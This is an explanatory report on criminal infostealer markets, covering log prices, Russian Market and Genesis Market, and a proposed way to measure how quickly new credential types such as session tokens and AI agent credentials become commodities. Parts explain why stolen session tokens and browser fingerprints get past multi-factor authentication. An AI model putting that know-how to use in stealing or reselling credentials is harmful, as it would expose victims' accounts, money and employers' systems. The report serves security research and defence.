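# How Criminal Malware Markets Adapt to Each New Kind of Stored Credential

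## What do infostealers steal, and how is it sold?

An infostealer is a malicious program that copies the secrets stored on an infected computer and sends them to its operator. Passwords saved in the browser are the classic target. Most infostealers also take cryptocurrency wallet keys and cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a person logged in to websites. On a programmer's machine, they may also find the keys that programs use to access online services. Many infostealers finish within a minute, according to Secureworks, a security company. The operator gets one bundle of data per computer, which criminals call a log. They sell logs, trade them and sometimes give them away.

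Communications of the ACM's *The Infamous Infostealers* traces infostealers back to ZeuS, which stole online banking logins starting in 2006. Vidar appeared in 2018, and its developers rented it to other criminals. Under this arrangement, called malware-as-a-service, customers get finished malware with a control panel and updates, so they need little technical skill.

### One infection, from the game cheat to the sale

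In February 2026 an employee of Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work, searched for cheats for the game Roblox. (An AI agent is software in which a language model acts for a user through tools, files and accounts.) Lumma, an infostealer for rent, infected the computer. Hudson Rock, a company that collects stolen logs, reconstructs the infection from the log in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock found that the log contained the browser history with the searches for cheats, the employee's Google Workspace login, and the keys and logins for several developer services.

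The damage then spread to a second company, the web host Vercel. According to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud systems and took tokens that users had given its product so it could act in their accounts. One token came from a Vercel employee who had granted the product full access to a Google work account. The intruder took over that account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal settings. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, soon offered Vercel's data for sale, though an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor. One blog post, *Vercel Breach* (2026), puts the asking price at $2 million.

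Nobody has publicly shown how the log got from the person who ran Lumma to the intruder at Context.ai. They may be the same person, or the intruder may have bought the log or found it for free. Hudson Rock links this infection to the intrusion because it was the only Context.ai infection in its database and had been there for over a month. That makes the link likely but not certain.

*Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a shop that in November 2026 offered the log of a computer at a Canadian eye clinic for $10. The listing included a guess that the computer was at the front desk, along with counts of its saved passwords (11) and cookies (574). Hudson Rock matched several of the shop's logs to real infections, some less than a day old, but did not confirm that anyone had completed a purchase.

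A criminal case involving games on Steam, a large online game store, illustrates the fraud at the end of the chain. ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns Gamers of Malware Hidden in Steam Games* (2026) notes that some of these games were harmless at first and received their malicious code in a later update. TechSpot's *FBI arrests 21-year-old accused of infecting 8,000 PCs with malware* (2026) gives the FBI's figures as about 8,000 infected computers and at least $220,000 taken from roughly 80 wallets. So about one computer in a hundred yielded any cryptocurrency, and the average loss was about $2,750 per wallet, or $27.50 per infected computer. That $27.50 is well above the $10 that the clinic's log would have sold for, and it comes from only one kind of secret. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal says in Communications of the ACM that criminals look for cryptocurrency first, which fits these figures and suggests that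 the most valuable coins have probably been taken before a log reaches a shop.

Players can be at risk even if they don't look for cheats. In autumn 2026, attackers altered scripts that the official launcher of the game Goddess of Victory: NIKKE loads from its publisher's servers. The launcher then installed malware that *Attackers turn NIKKE’s game launcher into malware* (Cocolas, 2026) calls a full-featured infostealer. *Hacked NIKKE launcher fed PC players a password stealer* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that it could collect browser passwords, cookies and wallet data, and that it also searched for developers' credentials and API tokens. A player who writes code on the same computer could therefore lose an employer's keys as well as the game account.

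### Who does what

The developer earns a living by renting out the malware. A Secureworks list of malware prices from early 2023 has RedLine at $150 a month or $900 outright, Raccoon at $200 a month, and Vidar at prices from $130 for a week to $750 for three months. Customers had to find their own way to get Raccoon onto victims' computers. Distributing infostealers is a separate trade, and the people in it plant fake downloads in search results, buy advertisements, send phishing mail, or pay to have infostealers installed on machines that other malware has already infected. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes a group that rents out Amadey, a program that installs other programs, to customers who use it to deliver StealC, an infostealer that is also rented.

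The roles in the Steam case seem to have been split in much the same way, though no court has yet tested the allegations. According to the complaint described in Local 10's *Feds accuse Broward man in video game malware conspiracy* (2026), the accused man financed and procured the malware and helped market the games. Investigators suspect that somebody else wrote the malware.

A few sellers supply most of the logs on Russian Market, the best-known shop for them. Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) attributes nearly 70% of the shop's listings since 2021 to three sellers. In the first half of 2025, the top three, a slightly different group, accounted for 81%. These sellers switch between malware families. The largest used Vidar and StealC in 2024, then moved to Lumma and two newer families. Because so few sellers supply most of the logs, a new kind of secret can reach buyers soon after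 one or two popular families begin to collect it.

A single log can serve many buyers because they want different things. One wants a payment account, another wants a gaming account to resell, and a third wants only the login to an employer's network. That third buyer is often an access broker, who tests stolen logins and resells the working ones at a premium, for instance to ransomware gangs. Microsoft reports that some company break-ins follow within 48 to 72 hours of the theft, while other credentials go unused for months. Since a log is a file, a seller can also copy it and sell it again. The shop that Markovic describes has a second catalogue that sells single logins and cookies by quantity, and InfoStealers' *The New Era of Initial Access* describes lookup services where customers pay to search stolen data without buying a particular log.

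### What each secret is worth to a thief

A stolen secret's value to criminals depends mostly on how long it stays valid after the theft, how many steps it takes to turn it into money, and whether it gets past multi-factor authentication, the second check (such as a code on a phone) that many services require after the password.

| Secret | What it is | How long it stays valid | Past multi-factor authentication? | Route to money |
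|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | What a person types to log in | Until the owner changes it, often years | No, where the service demands a second check | Short for a poorly protected payment account, otherwise resale |
| Cookie | Data that a website leaves in the browser | From one sitting to years, as the site decides | Only if it carries a session token | None by itself |
| Session token | A string that proves a user has already logged in, often stored as a cookie | Hours to months, until it expires or the service cancels it | Usually; the user has already passed the check | Short, but only while the session lasts |
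| Wallet key | The secret that authorizes payments from a cryptocurrency wallet | As long as the wallet exists; nobody can cancel it | Usually; the key alone is enough to pay | Shortest of all: the thief moves the coins |
| API key | A long-lived secret with which a program identifies itself to an online service | Until the owner cancels it, often months or years | Usually; no person is there to answer a prompt | Use of the service at the owner's cost, or resale of that use |
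| Cloud key | An API key or token for rented computing, storage or data | Long for permanent keys, hours for temporary tokens | Usually | Computing on the victim's bill, or data to sell or hold to ransom |
| Agent credential | Any secret an AI agent stores in order to act: model keys, tokens for connected accounts, device keys | Mixed, because the set is mixed | Mostly; the owner approved the connection earlier | Depends on what the agent can reach |

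The categories overlap. The token that opened the Vercel employee's account counts as an agent credential because an AI product held it to act for its user, but the intruder later took it from Context.ai's systems, not from the infected computer. A large number of cookies means little. Most of the 574 on the clinic's computer were probably preferences and advertising trackers, and a buyer would care about the few that still held a live session.

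Passwords have been falling in this ranking. Boyton and Sancho argue in *From Stealers to Systems* that logs containing only passwords are losing value because more of those passwords fail against multi-factor authentication. Passkeys are a further obstacle for thieves because they replace the password with a key that stays bound to the owner's device. Session tokens keep their value because services issue them after the user has passed all these checks.

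### What the goods used to cost

*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) is the most careful public study of prices, but its data end in June 2022. It uses three datasets, one for each stage of the trade. The first holds 1.8 million victim records from 245 collections of logs that 14 malware networks released online in 2019 and 2020. The second, crawled from Genesis Market between April 2019 and May 2022, records offers to sell access to the browser sessions of about half a million victims. The third comes from Database Market, which sold single online accounts. It covers 33,896 pages crawled between November 2021 and June 2022, with prices taken from a random sample of 599.

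On Genesis Market, which sold access to whole infected computers, 91% of prices were between $1 and $20, with a median of $5. On Database Market, which sold single accounts, 91% were between $1 and $30, with a median of $7, so one account typically cost more than access to a whole computer. The average Genesis victim had 48 compromised services, and 48 accounts at Database Market's median price would come to $336. A retailer would have made less than that, because many of the accounts must have been dead or worthless, but the markup paid for the work of finding the good ones.

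Nurmi and colleagues also fitted a line to the Genesis prices:

price in dollars = 0.05 × number of compromised services + 6.26

Each further service added five cents. A victim with 48 services would cost $8.66, most of it the fixed part of the price. The line doesn't account for which services they were, and the victim's country made no difference to the price. Genesis seems to have charged roughly per machine and left buyers to work out what was on it. With the AI-written profiles of November 2026, buyers have less to work out themselves.

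Nurmi and colleagues tested whether the shops sold what infostealers had stolen. They picked 2,116 Genesis victims with at least five services that no other victim had, then searched the leaked logs for the same combinations of services and the same country. They found 106 matches, or 5%. The matches show that infostealers supplied the shops, and the true overlap must be larger because the test is so strict. The prices are weaker evidence because they are all asking prices, and nobody outside the shops knows what buyers paid.

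### Russian Market and the trade in 2026

Russian Market, the shop in Rapid7's study, opened in early 2020 selling remote access to hacked computers. It added stolen payment cards in 2021 and logs late that year. Buyers could filter the logs by country, operating system and malware family, or search for logins at a particular company. In October 2022, according to Secureworks, the shop began taking advance orders, so buyers were no longer limited to what infections had already brought in. A customer who deposited $1,000 could request credentials for a named organization or application, with no guarantee that a seller would deliver them.

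By the end of February 2023, Secureworks counted 5.35 million logs for sale there. Rapid7 counted only about 30,000 new logs a month in the first half of 2025, at a typical price of $10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the shop would have had to add more than 300,000 logs a month to build its 2023 stock from nothing. It may have taken over old stock, or supply may have moved to other channels. Rapid7's count may also be low, because it says the shop obstructs automated collection.

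Counts for the whole market disagree just as much. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in August, reports 1.7 billion stolen credentials and 7.4 million infected devices for the first six months of 2026, or about 285,000 devices a week. InfoStealers (2026) counted 34,254 for the week from July 27 to August 3, around an eighth as many. A police action against StealC and Amadey in June may explain a little of the gap, but differences in what each tracker can observe probably explain most of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026) links those two programs alone to over 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May.

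Flashpoint's own counts are more useful for the trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staggering 800% Rise in Infostealer Credential Theft* (2025) reports that a year earlier the company had counted 5.8 million devices and 1.8 billion credentials. Over the year, the number of devices rose by more than a quarter while the number of credentials fell slightly, so the average per device fell from about 310 to 230. That average may still include many duplicates. eSecurity Planet's *Operation Endgame Disrupts StealC Malware Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the police action in June recovered 25.6 million unique credentials from over 385,000 systems, or about 66 per system.

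The leading families in Flashpoint's count are Vidar, StealC and Lumma (including clones such as Remus). Of these, only Vidar was also among the three families that produced almost all the logs on Russian Market in early 2023. The other two were Raccoon and RedLine.

Criminals no longer have to rent an infostealer themselves. Boyton and Sancho describe programmes that charge nothing up front and take a share of the proceeds, as ransomware gangs do with their affiliates. The affiliate usually keeps 70 to 80%. One programme that advertised in October 2025 offered 85%, along with a ready-made download page and a choice of rented infostealers. When police disrupted Lumma, the programme's operators replaced it with another family. The programme had more than 150 users and collected over 30,000 logs in six months, or roughly 200 each. At $10 a log, that would be $2,000 per user, of which the user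 would keep $1,700. This is not much for half a year, and 77% of users ran campaigns of no more than two weeks. Presumably the few who make real money do so by finding a rare valuable log or a wallet before the rest goes to a shop.

Prices in 2026 depend heavily on age and content. Microsoft reports prices of $10 to $50 for an ordinary log and $100 or more for one with bank or company accounts, but it also cites logs at $2, and the shop with the AI-written profiles starts at $0.25. Boyton and Sancho see a glut pushing prices down. Fresh logs seem to be an exception. The Russian security company BI.ZONE found that they were almost 13% more expensive in August 2026, according to CNews' *Свежие данные в логах стилеров подорожали почти на 13%* (2026), and Аргументы Недели's *Эксперты* (2026) reports that the rise took place over one year. Nurmi and colleagues had called stolen access a perishable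 good. Session tokens stop working sooner than passwords do, so if the market comes to depend on them, buyers should pay more for logs from the last few hours.

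## When is a stolen credential a commodity, and how can the delay be measured?

Anyone with $10 can buy an ordinary log on Russian Market without knowing the seller or haggling. A thief with a kind of credential that nobody has traded before must find a buyer, persuade them that it works, and agree on a price. Commoditization is the change from such rare, negotiated deals to a standard product that anyone can buy at a posted price.

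### Which criminal goods become commodities?

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) surveyed research on the criminal economy and described a shift towards specialists. Early spammers had to send the mail, build the online shop, take the payments and ship the goods themselves. In one of the survey's examples, a later spammer sells fake handbags on Twitter and buys nearly everything needed for the business from others, including the accounts. The merchant who supplies those accounts pays people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

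Thomas and colleagues call an activity a profit center if it takes money from victims and a support center if it sells something to other criminals. Emptying a wallet is a profit center, and selling logs is a support center. Support centers depend on profit centers, because buyers won't keep paying for stolen secrets that nobody can turn into money. Criminals constantly try new schemes. Most schemes fail, but the few that earn well attract competitors and become "commodity crimeware". The survey left open how many criminals work this way, and Nurmi and colleagues later objected that its evidence for the chain of trades was circumstantial.

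*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence. It takes its definition of a commodity from transaction cost economics, which studies when a business makes something itself and when it buys it. A good is a commodity if the offers are interchangeable, the sellers compete, and buyer and seller don't need to know each other. Malware built for one customer isn't a commodity, because that customer can't easily switch to another seller.

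"Plug and Prey?" analysed about 44,000 listings and over 564,000 transactions from eight anonymous markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the listings into ten kinds of goods and services that a criminal business might buy, plus retail goods such as small batches of Netflix accounts.

Cash-out, which covers stolen cards, PayPal accounts, bank logins and money laundering, had 12,125 listings and brought in nearly $7.9 million, or 93% of the revenue from all ten kinds. Hosting had 20 listings and brought in $1,182 in six years. Van Wegberg and colleagues found no offers of customer support for scams, malicious JavaScript, or code that alters a bank's web page in the victim's browser, even when they searched the whole dataset by keyword. Another 6,310 listings were custom orders, each for a single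 buyer, which makes them closer to negotiated deals than to commodities.

Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that commoditization was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed". In *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf*, their university, TU Delft, contrasts this finding with the popular image of a "cybercrime IKEA".

Stolen credentials were among the successes in this study, but it can't show how far the log trade has been commoditized by 2026. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and to goods that need a good search function. Infostealers are now sold by subscription and logs are sold through searchable shops, so a study of anonymous markets would miss much of this trade. The study's warning that a new credential may never become a commodity still applies.

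### The five milestones

Commoditization is gradual, so measuring its speed requires fixed points. Five milestones can serve as those points, each with a test we can check against public evidence.

| Milestone | Test | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The maker launches the technology to the public | A private trial |
| First theft | Someone publicly reports, for the first time, that criminal malware has stolen the credential | A researcher's demonstration |
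| Dedicated collection | A named infostealer has a rule or module written for the credential | A general file sweep that happens to pick it up |
| Standard collection | Most leading infostealer families take it by default | An option that customers have to switch on |
| Separate sale | Buyers can search, filter or pay for it as its own product | A log that happens to contain it |

A general file sweep collects whole classes of files, so it can pick up a new credential by accident within days of the launch. If reported, that counts as a first theft, but it is weak evidence of demand. A rule written for one particular credential is better evidence, because its developer presumably expects the credential to be worth something, or at least expects customers to think so.

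The test for standard collection depends on which families lead at the time, and the leaders change quickly. Only Vidar was a leader in both early 2023 and 2026. A credential could therefore lose its standard status because police shut down a family that took it, even if no developer removed a rule.

Separate sale is a weaker condition than the definition in *Plug and Prey?*, since a single shop with one search filter can meet it without any competition. But any buyer may be able to get the credential long before that, mixed in with other data in $10 logs. Separate sale marks the point at which a seller thinks the credential is worth sorting out from the rest.

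A delay is the time between any two of these milestones:

delay = date of the later milestone − date of the earlier milestone

The milestones don't have to follow the table's order. For example, keys that leak from somewhere other than infected computers could have buyers of their own before most infostealers look for them.

### How to count "not yet"

Suppose that a company launches a new kind of login token in January 2020, and that the token then has the following (invented) history.

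| Milestone | Date | Delay since release |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2020 | – |
| First theft | July 2021 | 18 months |
| Dedicated collection | January 2022 | 24 months |
| Standard collection | January 2024 | 48 months |
| Separate sale | Not by December 2026 | At least 83 months |

Leaving out the last row because it has no date would make criminals look faster than they are, since slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. For example, if two more invented tokens reached separate sale after 30 and 42 months, the average delay without the unfinished case would be 36 months. Including the first token, which is still not sold separately after 83 months, raises the average to at least (30 + 42 + 83) / 3, or about 52 months, and it keeps rising for as long as that token stays off the market. The median is more useful here, because it is 42 months however long the first token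 takes.

A minimum delay is also different from a measured one. If a fourth token had come out in October 2026 and had not become a commodity by December, its delay would be "at least two months", which is true but almost uninformative. Averaging it in as exactly two months would make criminals appear to adapt even faster.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long an illness lasts. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) lists right truncation as one of three main biases. It arises when the data leave out people for whom the later event hasn't happened yet. In *Inference of COVID-19 epidemiological distributions from Brazilian hospital data* (2020), correcting for cases cut off at either end of the study period raised the average time from hospital admission to death from 10.0 to 10.8 days.

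That correction was small because 95% of the deaths came within 35 days of admission. It worked by leaving out patients admitted too recently, which is easy when there are thousands. There are only a handful of credential types to compare, and some take years to reach a milestone, so it makes more sense to keep them all and state a minimum delay for any that haven't reached it yet.

### How public reports distort the dates

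A report of a theft proves only that the theft had happened by then, so the measured delay from release to first theft is a maximum, and the true delay may be much shorter. The measured delay between two later milestones can be too long or too short. For example, if researchers notice the first theft a year late but spot the first dedicated module immediately, the measured delay between them will be a year too short.

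Thomas and colleagues caution that researchers mostly see criminals who use forums, and miss both the careful ones who avoid them and the gangs that do everything themselves. A gang that steals cloud keys and uses them itself would never list them for sale, so separate sale of the keys could seem to start late, or never, even if thieves were already profiting from them.

Changes in the amount of reporting can create a false trend in the measured delay. For example, criminals might take exactly 12 months to start stealing a credential launched in 2012 and just as long for one launched in 2024. If researchers take a year to notice the first theft and a month to notice the second, the measured delays are 24 and 13 months. Criminals then appear to have become almost twice as fast, but the difference comes entirely from faster detection. Right truncation adds to this effect, since a credential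 launched two years ago can't yet have a measured delay of more than two years.

Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection, and announcing a first is good publicity for them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, mention "threat inflation by security vendors", and van Wegberg and colleagues complain of "somewhat alarmist language" in industry reporting. If a vendor presents a general file sweep as a targeted attack, dedicated collection appears to have started earlier than it did. Malware developers may exaggerate too, because a long list of things their product can steal helps to sell it. Analysis of the malware itself is therefore better evidence than a press release or a criminal's advertisement.

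Public databases of security incidents are also heavily skewed towards incidents that companies must disclose and large ones that reach the news, according to *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016). A token stolen from a teenager's gaming computer rarely meets either condition, so a new kind of theft may go unrecorded until it hits a well-known company.

### Why an asking price is not a sale price

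Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, asked why anyone would sell a card number for 50 cents if it gave access to $2,000. They answered that the chat channels where criminals traded at the time were "markets for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Cheats, known as rippers, took payment and delivered nothing, or sold the same secret several times.

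The economist George Akerlof had shown how badly such a market can fail. Suppose that the quality q of a product is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that sellers will accept any price above q, and that buyers would pay up to 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. When they can't, sellers offer only items of quality below p at any price p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than p, so no trade takes place at any price.

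The criminal channels hadn't collapsed completely, but Herley and Florêncio thought that rippers imposed a heavy tax on trade there. In their illustration, a card number costs $3.50, a good one yields $35, and buyers want to double their money. If a share q of the numbers comes from rippers and is worthless, then 35 × (1 − q) = 7, so q is 0.8. Experienced criminals would avoid the tax by dealing with partners they already knew, leaving the open channels to beginners and rippers.

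Herley and Florêncio wrote that "offered for sale does not mean sold", and none of the main studies they reviewed had confirmed a single sale of illicit goods. The security company Symantec had totaled the asking prices of stolen cards at $163 million and put the cards' potential worth at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio instead assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave $82 million, a figure they still considered too high.

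Their argument is weaker for later markets, many of which hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive and publish reviews of sellers. Van Wegberg and colleagues could therefore use reviews as a minimum count of sales. They estimated AlphaBay's sales of all goods at about $223 million, but a US court filing put the market's deposits at around $450 million, which they think is somewhat too high. Cheating also continues. Sophos, a security company, found that one network of scam sites aimed at criminals had received over $132,000, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

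Individual list prices can be wrong. A seller who has run out of stock may set a very high price to keep the listing open without attracting orders. In one such case, van Wegberg and colleagues learned the real price only because a customer had written "good product for $10". Some card sellers listed their goods at zero and hid the price in the shipping costs. Even a believable price doesn't guarantee a sale. *Go See a Specialist?* (2020), by van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, reports that one listing can sell well while an identical one fails. The date of separate sale therefore marks when a credential was offered, and the first purchase may come later or never.

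### Why would criminals wait?

Allodi and colleagues offer an explanation for long delays, based on exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in software to break into computers. Earlier research had found that mass attackers used only about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws. Allodi and colleagues call such attackers work-averse. Developing an exploit is expensive and keeping an old one in use is cheap, so it pays to wait until the old one stops bringing in enough money. They derive the best time T* to introduce a new exploit:

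T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

C is the cost of developing the exploit and r is the revenue per victim, so C/r is the number of victims needed to recover the cost. N is the number of target computers, Δθ is the extra share of them that the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners fix the flaws, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when the exploit costs more to develop and shorter when it would reach more new victims.

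Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records from over a million computers, collected in July 2013. They paired attacks on similar computers and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only when the attacks were about 800 days apart, and even at 1,000 days about 20% of the pairs still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), estimated the life of an exploit at two years and found that new exploits followed software updates rather than the discovery of flaws.

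The records covered at most about three years per computer, so they miss the longest delays. The regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could fit, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers. They doubt that a skill shortage is the cause, because many sellers compete in the underground markets.

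If infostealer developers are work-averse too, they should turn to a new credential when an old one loses its value, as passwords are doing. The timing would then depend more on the spread of multi-factor authentication than on when the new credential came out.

The comparison is limited, however, because a new collection rule probably costs much less than a new exploit and doesn't replace anything, since the malware can keep taking passwords from the same computer. When the cost is close to zero, attackers no longer have a reason to wait under the model, and they may add a new target even if it brings in little. A long delay would then have to come from the difficulty of making money from the credential. Herley argued in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong* (2012) that this was already true of bank passwords, which were easy to steal even though the accounts were very hard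 to empty. By that logic, a wallet key, which gives direct access to money, should pass the milestones sooner than a credential whose buyers must first work out how to use it.

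## How long did browser cookies and session tokens take?

Netscape introduced cookies in 1994, and more than twenty years passed before a criminal shop built its business around them. A stolen cookie is awkward to use because it opens an account only if it contains a session token, only until the website ends that session, and sometimes only in a browser that resembles the victim's.

ZeuS, banking malware from 2006, inspired many variants after its source code leaked in March 2011, according to Secureworks. Secureworks doesn't mention cookies among the things ZeuS stole, so the date of the first cookie theft remains unknown. Criminals who ran banking malware themselves had little need to copy cookies. Campobasso and Allodi (2020) point out in *Impersonation-as-a-Service* that an attacker who controls a victim's computer can hijack a logged-in session without reproducing it elsewhere. Cookies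 become worth selling when one person infects the computer and another wants access to the accounts.

### What Genesis Market sold

Genesis Market brought those two people together. It was an invitation-only shop that sold access to infected computers, which it called bots, until the FBI and its partners seized its domains in April 2023. KrebsOnSecurity quotes its slogan: "Our store sells bots with logs, cookies, and their real fingerprints."

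Genesis Market more likely opened to the public in March 2018 than in late 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives the March 2018 date, and Trellix's *Genesis Market No Longer Feeds The Evil Cookie Monster* and Recorded Future's *Session Hijacking and MFA Bypass* (2022) also give 2018. Campobasso and Allodi wrote that the market had operated since late 2016. They used a pseudonym for it, but a Dutch interview with Campobasso, *Hoe een illegale marktplaats (niet) werd opgerold* (2023), identifies it as Genesis. The oldest infection in their data is from December 2017, which doesn't settle the opening date because the market may have opened with old stock or sold its earliest bots before the researchers arrived.

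According to the Dutch Police, the buyer of a bot received fingerprints, cookies, saved logins and the data that browsers fill into forms. Campobasso and Allodi also list answers to security questions, bank balances and card numbers. The Department of Justice counted over 80 million logins from more than 1.5 million computers, or about 53 per computer. This is close to the average of 48 compromised services that Nurmi and colleagues found.

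A browser fingerprint is a set of details by which a website can recognize a device, such as the browser version, language, installed fonts and location. Many services compare these details at each login with the user's usual ones. If they match, the password is enough. If they don't, the service asks for a second check or refuses the login. This practice, called risk-based authentication, is why Genesis sold cookies together with fingerprints. Some services also check the fingerprint after the login, so they may notice when a cookie is used on an unfamiliar device. Genesis gave its customers a browser and a plug-in that loaded both the cookies and the fingerprint, which made the buyer look like the victim. Campobasso and Allodi cite earlier research in which attacks that used such details, gathered by phishing sites, were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks with ordinary leaked passwords.

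However, only 4.3% of the bots in the 2020 study had the slogan's "real fingerprints", taken directly from the victim's device. For the rest, Genesis offered to generate a plausible fingerprint from the other stolen data.

Genesis also kept its stolen data up to date. Unlike an infostealer that finishes within a minute, the malware behind Genesis stayed on the computer and kept sending data. The Dutch Police say buyers received a notice when a victim changed a password, and Secureworks says buyers had exclusive access to the bot, including updates. Campobasso and Allodi measured the time between each infection and its latest update. The median was between ten hours and four days, depending on when the infection occurred, and a few bots were still receiving updates after several months. The researchers bought nothing for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check whether the updates reached customers.

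Trellix found that Genesis ran its own collection scripts on computers that AZORult, Raccoon, RedLine or DanaBot had already infected, so every bot came in the same format regardless of which malware had infected the computer. This brought cookies close to being a commodity, which *Plug and Prey?* defines as requiring interchangeable offers and competing sellers. However, Genesis was itself the only seller until February 2023, when it began recruiting others.

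Genesis's competitors sold rawer data. An analyst quoted by The Record called Genesis unique among credential shops, including Russian Market and 2easy, because it let criminals impersonate a victim's browser. Intel 471 thought Genesis appealed mainly to low-level fraudsters, while more advanced criminals preferred raw data they could process automatically, which Genesis didn't offer.

### What raised the price of a bot?

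Campobasso and Allodi got into Genesis by collecting invitation codes on criminal forums and opened eleven accounts. The market's operators banned five of them for suspicious browsing, so the researchers slowed their crawler down and made it take breaks like a human visitor. They recorded about 262,000 bots, infected between December 2017 and March 2020. They also recorded which accounts each bot contained for a random sample of 13,512 bots. They had planned a sample twice as large, but about half of the chosen bots disappeared from the shop before the crawler reached them. If those bots were the ones that sold quickly, the sample leans towards less popular stock.

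A regression on 7,123 bots at full price then estimated how much each feature added to the asking price when the others stayed the same.

| Feature of the bot | Effect on the asking price |
|---|---|
| Has an account at a cryptocurrency service | +$10.12 |
| Has a bank or payment account | +$6.20 |
| Has an account at an online shop | +$3.22 |
| Has an account for email, streaming, delivery or similar services | +$2.31 |
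| Has a social media account | +$1.68 |
| Each real fingerprint | +$1.11 |
| Ten times the income per person in the victim's country | about +$0.97 |
| Each account of any kind | +$0.10 |

These features explain 79% of the variation in price. Genesis took into account what was on each machine and charged more for accounts that lead directly to money. The simpler line that Nurmi and colleagues fitted gave the misleading impression that the shop charged roughly per machine.

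The number of cookies had no statistically significant effect on the price. Campobasso and Allodi took this to mean that cookies didn't play a central role in the attacks. The count may instead be a bad measure of value, as with the 574 cookies from the eye clinic. The shop showed buyers how many cookies each browser held, but not which ones still worked.

### What made a bot sell?

For their second study, Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, found a way to observe sales. Genesis removed a bot from its listings when somebody bought it, so a bot that disappeared and stayed away had almost certainly been a sale. (Customers could also reserve a bot for half an hour, but an unsold one then came back.)

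From January 21 to June 30, 2021 (161 days), the researchers' crawlers visited the shop at midnight Moscow time, sampled a random quarter of the day's new bots, and checked for six days whether they were still listed. Of the sales they observed, 58% happened within the first day, and sales had almost stopped by the sixth. The main analysis therefore uses only first-day sales. It covers 11,357 bots, of which 1,193 (10.5%) sold. The crawlers missed bots that were both listed and sold between two visits.

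Buyers strongly preferred North American bots, which made up 12% of the supply but 35% of sales. European bots made up 62% of the supply and 44% of sales. Relative to supply, demand for North American bots was about four times as high as for European ones.

Many features of a bot overlap (more browsers usually means more cookies), so Campobasso and Allodi first converted them into uncorrelated combinations. They then estimated how each combination changed the odds of a sale, allowing for the different alternatives buyers had each day. Given one sold and one unsold bot, their model identified the sold one 77% of the time. The type of browser and its cookies made up about 40% of what the model explained, the operating system 17%, the wealth of the bot's country 9%, the kinds of accounts only 6%, and the price 3%.

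Genesis set its prices by the accounts, while buyers seem to have chosen mostly by browser, operating system and country. The browser result may partly reflect Genesis's plug-in, which was made for Chrome and probably made buyers more confident that a Chrome bot would work. The operating system result is even less certain, because almost all of the 122 bots with no system listed were sold, and the researchers suspect a quirk in the data.

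The rush to buy on the first day is better evidence that sessions mattered. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that buyers expected the tokens in fresh cookies to still be valid, but they couldn't test this because their model leaves out later sales. Fresh passwords are also better than old ones. But few people change their passwords within a week, so if the market sold only passwords, its listings shouldn't go stale in six days.

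Campobasso and Allodi estimate that Genesis listed nearly 98,000 new bots in those 161 days and sold between 20,000 and 28,000, for a total of $540,000 to $715,000. Most of the stock went unsold, much as Herley and Florêncio would have predicted, but the market still worked, with buyers making thousands of purchases a month.

### Why did the session token become worth more than the password?

A thief who has a session token can skip the login altogether, including the second check that multi-factor authentication requires after the password.

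A simple model illustrates the shift. Let v be the chance that a stolen password is still valid, m the share of accounts that would ask the thief for a second check, and s the chance that a stolen session is still live. If the second check always stops the thief, the token is more likely to work than the password when

s > v × (1 − m)

Suppose v is 90% and s is 30%. If 20% of accounts require a second check, the password works 72% of the time and is a much better buy than the token. If 80% require one, the password works only 18% of the time and the token is the better buy, even though the token itself has not changed. In this model, fingerprints are appealing because they lead some services to skip the second check, which lowers m.

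Evidence for this shift is mostly circumstantial. Recorded Future reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a surge in cookie theft in January 2021. It also found 14,905 references to cookies, session cookies or session hijacking in criminal posts over one year, with a steady rise from April 2021 to April 2022. That count depends on how many forums the company was watching, and "cookies" is a broad search term. Its account of an access broker who sold logins to company networks is more telling. When a password wasn't enough because the network required a second check, the broker looked in the same log for a cookie with a valid token.

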